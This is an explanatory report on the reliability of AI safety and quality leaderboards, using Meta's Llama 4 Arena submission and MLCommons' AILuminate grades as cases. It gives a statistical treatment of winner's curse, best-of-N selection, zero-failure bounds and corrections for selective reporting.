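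Testers soon noticed that Maverick did worse on other platforms than on Arena, even with the system prompt that Meta recommended, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The words "experimental chat version" in the announcement suggested that Arena had tested a different version. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons, with prompts, replies and votes. The experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted its ratings for length and formatting, the model dropped from second to fifth.

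LMArena said in an April 8 statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta had not interpreted LMArena's policy as it expects developers to. It also faulted Meta for not stating plainly that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was a version customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena promised to update its policies and add the downloadable version, which was on the leaderboard in 32nd place by April 12.

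Meta did not concede any wrongdoing. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, it told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. The article also noted that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", but had not stated that the result did not apply to the free model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and attributed the uneven quality to services still setting up the model. Those setup problems could explain poor results elsewhere in the first few days, but not why Meta quoted a score for a model it had not released.

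Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, told the Financial Times when he left the company that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun has also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

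The fall from 2nd to 32nd place probably exaggerates the difference in quality. The Decoder cautions that gaps between neighbouring models on Arena are often marginal. On the Elo scale, a model rated 20 points above another should win only about 53% of their comparisons.

*Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) quotes LMArena's assurance that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases publicly. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found no guarantee that the scored model and the released model are the same, and counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before launching Llama 4.

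Arena measures voters' preference for pleasing answers rather than safety. A violation rate rewards refusals, so a version built to win on a safety leaderboard might be dull and overcautious. Developers still have a similar opportunity to submit a different version from the one they release. MLCommons tests systems as black boxes, sending prompts and collecting replies, so it does not inspect the weights or filters behind an API. It forbids developers to advertise a grade for a changed system, but it would need other evidence to discover a switch.

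### Bare models and full systems on AILuminate

AILuminate's French table distinguishes bare models from AI systems. MLCommons defines a bare model as a standalone model with no external filters, and tests it in its default configuration. An AI system may include filters and other components, and MLCommons may configure it with options "per provider's instructions". The only AI system in the table, Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation, is graded "Very Good". The two bare models, Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 Mini, are graded "Good". The table has no entry for Mistral Large without moderation.

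MLCommons' detailed report on Mistral Large, *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, gives the violation rate at which each grade begins. These thresholds imply that the French reference system gave violating replies to about 30% of prompts on indiscriminate weapons, about 10% of prompts on hate, and about 20% on average across all twelve hazards. "Very Good" means less than half the reference rate, so the moderated system could have earned that grade with violating replies to almost 10% of prompts.

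Suppose a French company deploys Mistral Large without the moderation. The company can reasonably assume that its chatbot will produce at least as many violating replies as the graded system, since the moderation is there to stop them, but it cannot tell how many more.

The English table of September 2025, where the same model is "Fair" without moderation and "Good" with it, narrows the possibilities only slightly. Under those grades, moderation could have removed anywhere from almost none of the violations (if the rate fell from just above 1.5 times the reference rate to just below 1.5 times) to five-sixths of them (if it fell from 3 times to 0.5 times). If moderation removes the same share in French, the unmoderated model's violation rate is less than three times the French reference rate, which rules out "Poor" but leaves "Very Good", "Good" and "Fair" possible. The later English grades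 that Stanford HAI reports, "Good" without moderation and "Very Good" with it, would not rule out even "Poor", because they set no useful limit on the share of violations that moderation removed.

The company also cannot conclude that Mistral Large is a safer model than Gemma 2 9b. The French grades are for Mistral Large with moderation and Gemma 2 9b without it. In the English table, Gemma 2 9b has the higher grade, "Very Good", even though Mistral Large has moderation there too.

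MLCommons tells readers to consider the grade for the configuration they use. If there isn't one, a buyer can add the moderation used in the graded configuration or run its own test. AILuminate's open-source demo test contains about 1,200 prompts, a tenth of the practice set. At a violation rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the result would be about 0.9 percentage points, small enough to reveal a large effect from a missing filter. A buyer can use the demo to compare the model with and without the filter, but the results aren't comparable with the official grades because the demo uses Llama Guard as its evaluator.

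Even a buyer that uses the graded configuration usually adds something of its own. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) warns that a model with strong leaderboard results may still fail once a company adds its own data and filters and uses the model in longer conversations. The institute recommends testing a system through the same access its users have, with the real filters and tools in place.

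### Matches, mismatches and later changes

The error in a published violation rate, from the point of view of someone using the product today, has three parts:

published rate − current rate = e + (T − R) + (R − C)

Here T, R and C are true violation rates: T for the tested version, R for the version first released and C for the version customers use now. The error in measuring T is e, which comes from the choice of prompts, variation in replies and mistakes by the evaluator.

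If the developer releases the tested version and leaves it unchanged, T, R and C are equal and only e remains. Testing more prompts reduces only the random part of e. The published rate may still be too low if the developer chose this version because it had the best result.

If the developer releases a different version from the one tested, T − R measures the mismatch. Testing more prompts makes the tested version's rate more precise but does not reduce the mismatch. A developer that wants a good grade will tend to submit the safer version, which makes the published rate too low. The rate can also be too high. For example, a version tuned to please voters on Arena might be less safe than the released one. The operator can correct the error only by testing the released version, as LMArena did with Maverick.

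If the developer releases the tested version and changes it later, the published rate is right at first and then goes out of date. R − C can be positive or negative, since an update may fix a weakness or introduce one. Changes after release can be serious. xAI loosened Grok's filters in July 2025 and antisemitic messages soon followed, so a grade from June would have described a more restrained chatbot.

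These errors can partly cancel out. Suppose a chatbot has a true rate of 2% with a filter, and its developer measures 1.9%. The developer then sells the chatbot without the filter, which raises the rate to 5%, and a later update lowers it to 4%. The errors add up to −0.1 − 3 + 1 = −2.1, so the published rate is 2.1 percentage points too low.

When a developer changes a model on its own servers, outsiders may find the change hard to notice because the name and the API can stay the same. Downloaded weights don't change unless the user replaces them, although the filters and system prompt around them can. MLCommons ties each official score to a release of its benchmark but sets no expiry date for the score. It has also said that AILuminate must keep up with the latest versions of models, but the models in the English table of September 2025 were still from 2024.

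Retesting works only if the test is large enough. If an update raises a chatbot's violation rate from 2% to 3%, and the operator uses 1,000 independent prompts before the update and another 1,000 after, the difference between the two results has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The operator could easily miss the one-point rise. With 12,000 prompts each time, the standard deviation is 0.2 points and the rise would be clear. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to build tests before deployment that they can repeat afterwards, and to decide in advance what should trigger a new assessment.

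### When developers should choose

There is a good case for letting developers choose the version, because they know which system prompt, filters and settings they recommend. A leaderboard operator that guesses may test a setup that the developer doesn't intend anyone to use. Ghosh and colleagues note that some of the systems in AILuminate were accessed through APIs, where developers can add safeguards. They advise users of open models to follow the provider's instructions and run the entire system, including its filters. DeepSeek recommends that anyone who offers R1 as a service add a filter like its own, and it publishes the review prompt in its paper. Grading R1 without a filter would be harsh on a company that follows this advice.

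Operators also make mistakes that a developer might catch. Artificial Analysis, which tests models for general quality, at first did not accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began to accept them, Llama 4 Scout's score on its index rose from 36 to 43 without any change to the model, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose only from 49 to 50, according to The Decoder. A similar error on a safety test could make a cautious model look dangerous.

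This defence holds when the table clearly identifies the tested configuration, customers can get it and most of them will use it. A filter that runs by default in a developer's own service meets these conditions. An optional filter for downloadable weights may not, because some companies will leave it out to save money or avoid needless refusals. Publishing grades with and without the filter, as MLCommons did for Mistral in English, serves both customers who use it and those who don't.

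The recommended configuration is often the wrong one to test when measuring the risk of deliberate misuse. Someone who downloads R1 to get help with a crime has no reason to install DeepSeek's filter, so the 25.2% rate is more relevant to that risk than the 8.5% rate. A business that runs R1 behind an equivalent filter can reasonably care more about the 8.5% rate.

Developers can also fairly object to a public grade for an unfinished model, since its faults may be fixed before release. But a developer can no longer make that objection once it uses an experimental version's score to promote a release, as Meta did with Maverick.

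## The statistics of reporting the best of several submissions

A developer that tests several versions and releases the one with the highest score can mislead buyers by publishing that score, even though the released version earned it. Part of the highest score is usually luck in the test, so the score tends to overstate how well the version will perform for customers. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

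### Real gain and error

Suppose N variants of one chatbot are scored on a safety test where higher is safer. Their true scores vary around an average μ with standard deviation t, and the test adds an independent error with standard deviation s. If both are normally distributed, so are the measured scores, with standard deviation √(t² + s²), because the variances of independent quantities add.

Let c(N) be the expected value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. With two draws, the larger equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is zero in expectation and the gap is 2/√π, or 1.13, so c(2) is 0.56. For more draws the value comes from the integral

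c(N) = ∫ x × N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

which weights each value x by the chance that one draw lands there and the other N − 1 fall below it. The expected score of the published variant is then

μ + c(N) × √(t² + s²).

Part of this gain is real and the rest is error. True differences account for t²/(t² + s²) of the variance in measured scores, so a variant that scores d points above average is truly better, on average, by that fraction of d. The table gives the results when t and s are both 10 points, in which case half of the gain is real.

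| Variants tested | c(N) | Gain in published score | Real gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 16.4 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 28.3 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 31.8 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

With ten variants that average 500, the developer can expect to publish 521.8 for a chatbot whose true score is about 510.9. Customers get a safer chatbot than the average variant, but by only half the published margin. The first few variants raise the published score the most. Going from one variant to ten adds 21.8 points, and going from ten to fifty adds only another 10.

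The error depends on how much the variants differ in true safety. If all ten were equally safe (t = 0), the published score would still be 15.4 points too high on average, and none of the gain would be real. If t were 20, the average gain would be 34.4 points, of which only 6.9 would be error. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) points out that the risk depends on how close the best options are to each other relative to the uncertainty of the estimates, so a large sample doesn't protect against it when the leaders are nearly tied.

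Quadrupling the number of test prompts halves s, from 10 to 5. With t still at 10, the error falls from 10.9 points to 3.4, and the real gain rises from 10.9 to 13.8 because the developer picks truly safer variants more often.

Developers want the lowest violation rate, so the signs reverse. In the earlier example, six variants each have a true rate of 2%, the measurement error is 0.44 percentage points, and c(6) is 1.27. If the tests are independent, the lowest of the six results will average about 1.44%.

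### Releasing another variant

Customers get the real gain only if the developer releases the winning variant. If it releases one of the other nine at random, the published score overstates the released variant's true score by about 23 points. That is slightly more than the full gain of 21.8 because the other nine have a true average a little below 500.

A weaker developer can also overtake a stronger one just by testing more variants. Suppose developer A's variants average 500 and developer B's average 515, with t and s at 10 for both. A tests ten variants and publishes the best, while B submits one. A's published score averages 521.8 and B's averages 515, so A will rank higher about two times in three. But A's released model has an average true score of 510.9, about four points below B's, so a buyer who trusts the ranking will usually choose the less safe product.

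### Inflation at the top of leaderboards

Even if every developer submits only one model, the leader's score is probably too high, because it is the highest of all the scores on the list. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this inflation on 14 tests of general ability, in areas such as programming, customer service and following instructions. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven of the tests.

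Their method ranks the models again on random samples of the tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 tasks and 173 entries, it draws 268 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and records how far the new leader's score on those tasks exceeds the same model's score on all 500. After 5,000 draws, it averages the differences and scales the result down to allow for the smaller number of tasks. The two tied leaders had scored 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. Seven of the leaderboard's 13 new records in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that.

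Xu and colleagues checked the correction by ranking models on half of each test's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the leader's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. The largest inflation came from a test with 50 tasks. When the top models are truly tied, halving the inflation requires about four times as many tasks.

By contrast, league tables tend to understate the performance of units near the bottom, as Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) note in *Inference for Losers*. A chatbot that comes last on a safety leaderboard is therefore probably somewhat better than its score.

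None of the 14 tests measured safety, but the reasoning does not depend on what a test measures. Inflation is a particular concern where scores are close together, as on HELM Safety. The resampling method needs results for every prompt, so only MLCommons could apply it to AILuminate. It is also unreliable when failures are very rare. A system with no observed failures has none in any resample, so the method would estimate its error as zero.

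### A pass mark

Small errors can have large consequences when a leaderboard converts scores into grades. Most of AILuminate's grades compare a system with the reference system, but "Excellent" requires a violation rate below 0.1%. Ghosh and colleagues set this threshold beyond what systems could reach at the time, so the following calculation is an illustration.

With 12,000 prompts, a rate below 0.1% means at most 11 violations. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.125%, which is too high for the grade, should produce 15 on average. But the count varies from run to run, roughly according to a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. The chatbot therefore has a 0.18 chance of producing 11 or fewer and passing. If a single try passes with probability q, at least one of N independent tries passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N.

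| True violation rate | Expected violations | Passes on one try | Best of five | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 9.6 | 0.74 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 12 | 0.46 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| 0.125% | 15 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 0.15% | 18 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.2% | 24 | under 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A chatbot that meets the standard, with a rate of 0.08%, has a 74% chance of passing if its developer submits it once. The 0.125% chatbot has an 87% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. A developer that follows an informal norm of submitting once is therefore at a disadvantage against a competitor that keeps resubmitting a worse product. Retrying does little for a system with twice the permitted rate, so the grade still screens out clearly unsafe systems.

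The chance of passing also depends on whether the rule allows a violation rate of exactly 0.1%. Ghosh and colleagues describe the requirement in their text as less than 0.1%, but their table of grades allows exactly 0.1%, which would be 12 violations. If 12 violations are allowed, the chatbot with a 0.125% violation rate passes with probability 0.27 on one try, 0.79 on the best of five and 0.96 on the best of ten.

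Repeated tries help most, in relative terms, when violations are rare. The best of ten results for the 0.125% chatbot averages about nine violations instead of 15, which is almost 40% too low. The effect is smaller near the French threshold for "Very Good", a violation rate of about 10%. A system with a true rate of 10.4% has a standard deviation of only 0.28 points on 12,000 prompts, so its best result out of ten would average about 10.0%. Ten tries could still earn it a "Very Good", but they would understate its violation rate by only about 4%.

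Evaluator errors further complicate the top grade, "Excellent." Ghosh and colleagues say their evaluator wrongly flags many harmless replies because they designed it to miss as few harmful ones as possible. These errors largely cancel out in the relative grades, since the same evaluator also grades the reference system, but they don't cancel out for "Excellent." If the evaluator wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a thousand, a perfectly safe chatbot would average 12 recorded violations and miss the top grade more than half the time on a single try.

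### Tries on the same prompts

The probabilities for five and ten tries assume that the tries are independent, as if MLCommons drew 12,000 new prompts every time. But MLCommons reuses the same hidden prompts until it replaces them, so the tries share some of their random error.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the random error in a test score into two parts. Prediction noise arises because a model can give different answers to the same question. Data noise arises because the test contains one set of questions instead of another, equally good set. Their variances add up to the total variance. Rerunning a test on the same questions reveals only the prediction noise.

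Consider a chatbot that always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Its violation rate is 0.125% across all the prompts MLCommons might have written, so a typical hidden set would produce 15 violations. The actual set happens to contain only ten prompts that it fails, so it passes with ten violations on every run. This agreement between runs looks like precision, but the result is a third below the typical count, and reruns can't reveal the error. Reruns also wouldn't have helped the chatbot pass if the set had contained 16 such prompts. Taken over all possible prompt sets, the chance of passing is 0.18 whether the developer tries once or ten times.

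Real systems fall between this case and full independence. If half of the variance is common to all tries, the chance of passing on the best of ten is about 0.59, compared with 0.87 for independent tries. More generally, when the errors of N equally safe variants have a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected error shrinks from c(N) × s to c(N) × s × √(1 − ρ). The shared error remains, with a standard deviation of s × √ρ. It is as likely to help as to hurt, but nobody can detect it by comparing the variants because it affects them all equally.

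Studies of refusals support this intermediate picture. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled three replies to each prompt from several models. In 81.7% of prompt-model combinations, none of the three replies was a failure. A small number of prompts accounted for most of the failures, and several failed all three times, so a rerun will often repeat the same failures. But replies do vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B 20 times per prompt with different random seeds and temperatures, and found that a single run matched the majority verdict for 92.5% of prompts. If the other 7.5% can go either way, a run of a test with thousands of prompts has many chances to score well by luck.

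Variants with different weights are less alike than reruns of one system. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, trained 20 variants of each of three open models, changing the training data, the number of steps and other settings. They tested the variants on general knowledge and school mathematics. Across these families and smaller ones trained by similar methods, the typical correlation in average score was between 0.42 and 0.58. It was 0.81 in a family trained on preferences between answers, a method that changed the model very little. In their scenarios, 27 related variants required the same statistical allowance as 5 to 19 independent ones. Safety scores may have different correlations, particularly if some variants have filters and others don't.

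An operator can reduce the role of luck by averaging the results of several replies to each prompt. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, prediction noise (variation between a model's replies to the same question) usually contributes more to the uncertainty in their score difference than data noise (variation from the choice of questions). Averaging should therefore make it harder for a developer to win with a lucky run, though Wang's evidence comes from tests of general ability rather than safety.

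### Zero observed failures

MLCommons also grades each of AILuminate's twelve hazards separately, using the same scale and 1,000 prompts per hazard. A rate below 0.1% on one hazard therefore means the system had no violations on those prompts. Readers can easily mistake this for proof that the system never fails.

If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean result. This rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean result on 1,000 prompts supports only the claim that the rate is below 0.3%, three times the limit for "Excellent". Ruling out a rate of 0.1% or more takes about 3,000 prompts without a violation.

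Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests such as AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If a model has no failures on AdvBench, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.58% on its failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 test runs per model typically produce no failures. The limit is then 0.15%, and the result cannot show whether further training has made failures rarer or more common.

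The rule of three holds for a single try. If a developer tests N equally safe variants and reports one with no violations, the chance that at least one is clean is

1 − (1 − (1 − p)^n)^N.

If a model variant produces no failures on n test prompts, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is about 3/n. This limit is too low when a submitter tests several variants and reports only the best result. For example, a variant with a true failure rate of 0.15% has a 5% chance of producing no failures on 2,000 prompts, but if a submitter tests ten such variants independently, the chance that at least one produces no failures is 40%. Keeping that chance at 5% raises the limit to 3.7/n for two variants, 4.6/n for five and 5.3/n for ten.

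Hidden tries can remove almost all the evidence a clean result provides. Kaur compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. The chance of no harmful responses on 520 prompts is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, so a clean result is slight evidence for the lower rate. If the developer can pick the best of ten independent tries, the chance of at least one clean result exceeds 99.9% at both rates. A reader who knew about the ten tries would therefore learn almost nothing from the clean result about which rate is correct.

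The same thing can happen within a single official test if a reader looks only at the best hazard grade. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.3% on all twelve hazards has a 5% chance of a clean result on each. If the hazards are independent, it has a 46% chance of at least one clean result.

Larger tests and better methods of finding failures both help. By Kaur's formula, a clean result on about 4,600 prompts shifts the odds tenfold in favour of a failure rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%. A test designed to provoke failures can provide the same evidence with far fewer prompts if it provokes them much more often in unsafe models than in safe ones. MLCommons warns that a good result on its AILuminate benchmark means only that testing found no critical weaknesses, not that the model is safe.

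### Correcting the winner's score

**Shrinkage** moves the winner's score towards the average of all the variants. The adjusted score should keep a fraction of its original distance from that average equal to the real share, t²/(t² + s²). In the example with ten variants and t = s = 10, a score of 521.8 becomes 510.9. An operator with all ten scores can estimate t² by subtracting s² from their variance, but the estimate is rough with so few scores.

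Shrinkage works well if the true scores follow the assumed distribution. Suppose nine variants have no filter and the tenth has a very effective one. The tenth variant's lead is then mostly real, but shrinkage would remove much of it as if it were luck. Andrews and colleagues found a similar weakness in estimates of how well children from different American neighbourhoods do as adults. When they simulated selecting the best neighbourhoods in each of 50 areas, shrinkage reduced the winner's curse but didn't remove it. Its uncertainty ranges contained the true value between 1% and over 80% of the time, depending on the area.

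**Conditional inference** makes no assumption about how the true scores are distributed. Because the winning variant must have scored higher than the runner-up, Andrews and colleagues treat its score as a draw from a normal distribution truncated below at the runner-up's score. The corrected estimate is the true score that would make the observed score the median of that truncated distribution.

The size of the correction depends on the winner's lead. If the winner scores 522 and s is 10, a runner-up at 502 leaves the estimate almost unchanged, at 521.7. A runner-up at 517 lowers it to about 511. A runner-up at 521 lowers it to about 454, because a one-point win is what one would expect if the winner had barely been in contention and got very lucky. Such a low estimate mainly shows that the data contain little information. The ranges can also become useless in near ties, and *Valuing Winners*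 (2026) notes that they can be infinitely long.

Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method in most cases. It combines the conditional calculation with a wide range that is likely to contain the true score whichever option wins. In the neighbourhood data, the uncorrected estimate of the selected places' average benefit was 12.25 percentile points of adult income. The hybrid estimate was 10.27, with ranges averaging 3.58 points wide. The fully conditional estimate was 8.19, with ranges averaging 21.46 points wide.

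Their other main example shows that a disappointing follow-up doesn't prove that the original winner was lucky. In the 1980s an American trial called JOBSTART tested job training for school dropouts at 13 sites. The San Jose programme raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but attempts to copy it at 12 other sites failed. Simulations suggested that the best of 13 such sites could easily look almost $2,000 better than it was. However, San Jose was so far ahead of the others that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. The copies probably failed for other reasons. Similarly, a safety score that falls after release may reflect a change to the product as well as luck in the original test.

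**An allowance for N**, the number of tries, widens the margin of error. The Bonferroni method keeps the overall risk of a false claim to at most 5% by setting the risk for each try at 5% divided by N, and it is valid however the tries are related. The Šidák method sets the risk for each try at 1 − 0.95^(1/N), which is slightly higher and is exact for independent tries. With ten tries, both methods give a risk of about 0.5% each. A developer with a measured score of 521.8 and a standard error of 10 could claim with 95% confidence that the true score is above 505 if it had tested one variant, but only that it is above 496 if it had tested ten.

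An operator could build this allowance into a pass mark. Suppose it wants a chatbot with a true violation rate of 0.1% to have at most a 5% chance of earning "Excellent" on 12,000 prompts. It would have to allow at most six violations for a single submission, or three for the best of ten. AILuminate's limit of 11 gives such a chatbot a 46% chance on one try, so it is better understood as a cut-off for measured results than as a guarantee about the true rate.

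The allowance for multiple tries needs only their number, while conditional inference also needs the runner-up's score. This extra information often helps little. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that when the other options are no better than the benchmark, the conditional test is about as strict as the Šidák method. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) present a more flexible version that uses deliberate randomisation, and they name top-ranked models on leaderboards as one application.

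**Retesting the winner on fresh prompts** is the simplest correction. The new prompts had no influence on which variant won, so selection does not inflate the new score. In the running example, the expected new score is 510.9, the winner's average true score. The 0.125% chatbot's chance of earning "Excellent" falls from 0.87 with the best of ten to 0.18 on the new test. The operator has to publish the new result by itself, because averaging it with the original would keep half the inflation.

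Fresh prompts cost money, and setting aside part of a fixed budget for the retest leaves fewer prompts for choosing the best variant. In simulations based on JOBSTART, Andrews and colleagues found that choosing a site with half of the data reduced the average benefit of the chosen site by more than 25%. AILuminate is in a better position because its practice and official sets are random draws from the same pool, and MLCommons holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. A developer that chooses its best variant on the practice prompts and takes the official test once gets an official score without selection luck, as long as its practice runs include none of the hidden prompts.

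A retest does not correct errors that the evaluator repeats. If a variant won because it phrases harmful replies in a way the evaluator tends to miss, it will have the same advantage on the new prompts. Human raters could detect this by checking a sample of its replies.

### When the number of tries is unknown

Readers of a leaderboard usually don't know how many variants a developer tested, but they can still calculate a plausible range for the inflation because c(N) grows slowly. If the variants are equally safe and s is 10 points, the inflation is 15.4 points for ten independent tries and 22.5 for fifty. A reader who assumes ten tries when there were fifty would therefore underestimate the inflation by only about 7 points. Retesting on fresh prompts avoids the problem because it works for any N.

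Yang and Chen turn the question around and ask how many hidden variants a model's lead over a competitor could survive. For independent tries against a competitor with a known score, the answer follows from the Šidák method. If the lead is z standard errors, the largest number of tries that keeps the risk of a false claim at 5% is

ln(0.95) / ln(Φ(z)), rounded down.

A lead of two standard errors remains significant at the one-sided 5% level after correcting for up to two tries, a lead of 2.5 for up to eight, and a lead of three for up to 37. Readers can use these figures without accusing the developer of anything. If developers commonly test ten variants, a lead that remains significant for only two tries is weak evidence.

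Selection has less effect when the variants are related, so Yang and Chen plot the permitted number of tries against an assumed minimum correlation between the variants. They use the minimum because the average can be high even when one variant is very different from the rest and gives the developer another real chance of a lucky score. A lead that passes the test shows that at least one of the developer's variants is better than the competitor, though not necessarily the one it submitted.

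They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked freely downloadable models on general ability. Of 394 comparisons between neighbouring models from different developers, 391 lacked statistical support even if nobody had tested hidden variants. The typical lead was 0.17 standard errors. The top model in the first version of the board led by 2.61 standard errors, which would remain significant after correcting for up to 11 tries with the Bonferroni method, or 13 to 17 under the correlations they considered most relevant. It would not remain significant with 27 tries, the number of private variants that Singh and colleagues counted for Meta on Chatbot Arena, but a lead of 3.01 in the second version would. On a crowded board, then, random error alone makes the order of most neighbouring models unreliable, and hidden selection matters mainly for the few clear leads.

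The correlation has to be calculated from the score that determines the ranking. In one of Yang and Chen's families, two variants' results had a correlation of about 0.90 on individual questions but only 0.46 on overall scores. The overall score was the plain average of a mathematics test with 1,319 questions and a knowledge test with 14,042. The smaller test produced 91% of the random variation in that average, and the variants' results on it were much less correlated. HELM Safety also averages several tests with equal weight, so a small test could have the same outsized influence. The correlation also depends on what one treats as random. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects within the knowledge test instead of single questions, the correlation of the overall scores rose to 0.92.

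These calculations assume that the developer fixed its list of variants before seeing any scores. They do not cover a developer that uses each result to design the next variant.

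## Private testing on Chatbot Arena and the dispute over its effect

The best-documented case of developers testing many variants in private comes from Chatbot Arena, which measures general quality rather than safety. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues accused its operator, LMArena, of letting a few large companies test many variants and publish only the best score. LMArena, now called Arena, rejected most of their findings. Much of the dispute depends on how much the private variants differed in true quality, which neither side has measured.

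### From votes to ratings

LMArena turns visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives every AI model one score. If two models have scores A and B, the method assumes that the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A 38-point lead raises the leader's chance to 55%, and a 100-point lead raises it to 64%. LMArena's software calculates the scores that make the observed votes most probable. It can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

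The scores have random errors because they are estimated from a sample of votes. Singh and colleagues calculate that when a model faces opponents of equal strength, its score has a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000.

### Counting the private variants

LMArena leaves battles with unreleased models out of the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues had to look for private variants on the site. Between January and March 2025 their program collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and normally began by asking both models to identify themselves. LMArena discards votes once a model has revealed its identity, so these battles should not have affected the ratings. The private variants had codenames such as "kronus" and "goblin", but most named their developer when asked.

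The researchers attributed 27 private variants on the main board to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Cohere had four, OpenAI and NVIDIA had two each, and four other companies had one each. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate board for models that process images. The researchers could not identify the developers of 14 more variants and found no private variants from academic labs.

A model's answer about its own origin is imperfect evidence, partly because companies build on each other's models. NVIDIA's variants, for instance, gave their name as Llama Nemotron and their base model as Meta's Llama. The evidence for seven of the 27 variants attributed to Meta, all with "unicorn-engine" codenames, is just 18 answers in total. Without those seven, Meta would still have twice as many variants as Google. LMArena did not contest the count in its published reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard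 Illusion' Writeup*.

For their other findings, the researchers added public voting data, old copies of the leaderboard and data that LMArena had shared with Cohere. In total, they studied about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they had a stake in the outcome. They submitted Cohere's four private variants themselves for the study and reported that the company had never tested a private variant on Arena before. LMArena replied that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, including image models, which was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. LMArena also had a stake, since its ratings are useful only if people trust them.

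### Two experiments on the live site

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena objected that the gap is ordinary noise because the two confidence intervals overlap. The reported intervals extend about 21 points on either side of each score. If they are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 15. The 17-point gap is therefore about 1.1 standard errors, and two identical models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. LMArena is right that the gap is not unusual, but a developer that submitted both copies and published the higher score would still have gained four places by luck.

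The second experiment used two versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B. Both were finalists for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Their intervals are wider, at about 27 and 20 points either side, so the difference has a standard error of about 17. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur only about 3% of the time if the versions were equally good.

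The intervals in the second experiment also overlap by a few points, so overlap alone does not show that a difference is noise. The evidence for a real difference is still modest. Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the "extreme ends" of the scores the versions received, so the typical gap may have been smaller.

### The simulated gain

These experiments show what a developer might gain from two variants, but Meta had 27. Meta's private scores are not public, so Singh and colleagues simulated battles for a family of variants with an average true score of 1200 and estimated each variant's score with the Bradley–Terry model. With 20 variants, the best score was about 50 points above the average. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants, which seems to be left over from an earlier version.

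LMArena's technical critique, *Feedback on Figure 7*, addressed that earlier version, which it quoted as claiming 100 points for 20 variants. It made four objections:

- The simulation drew scores from a normal distribution and did not use the Bradley–Terry model.
- The researchers chose the spread of the variants' scores, and this choice determined the result.
- The error from picking the highest score shrinks as votes accumulate.
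- The simulation mixed real differences between variants with random error.

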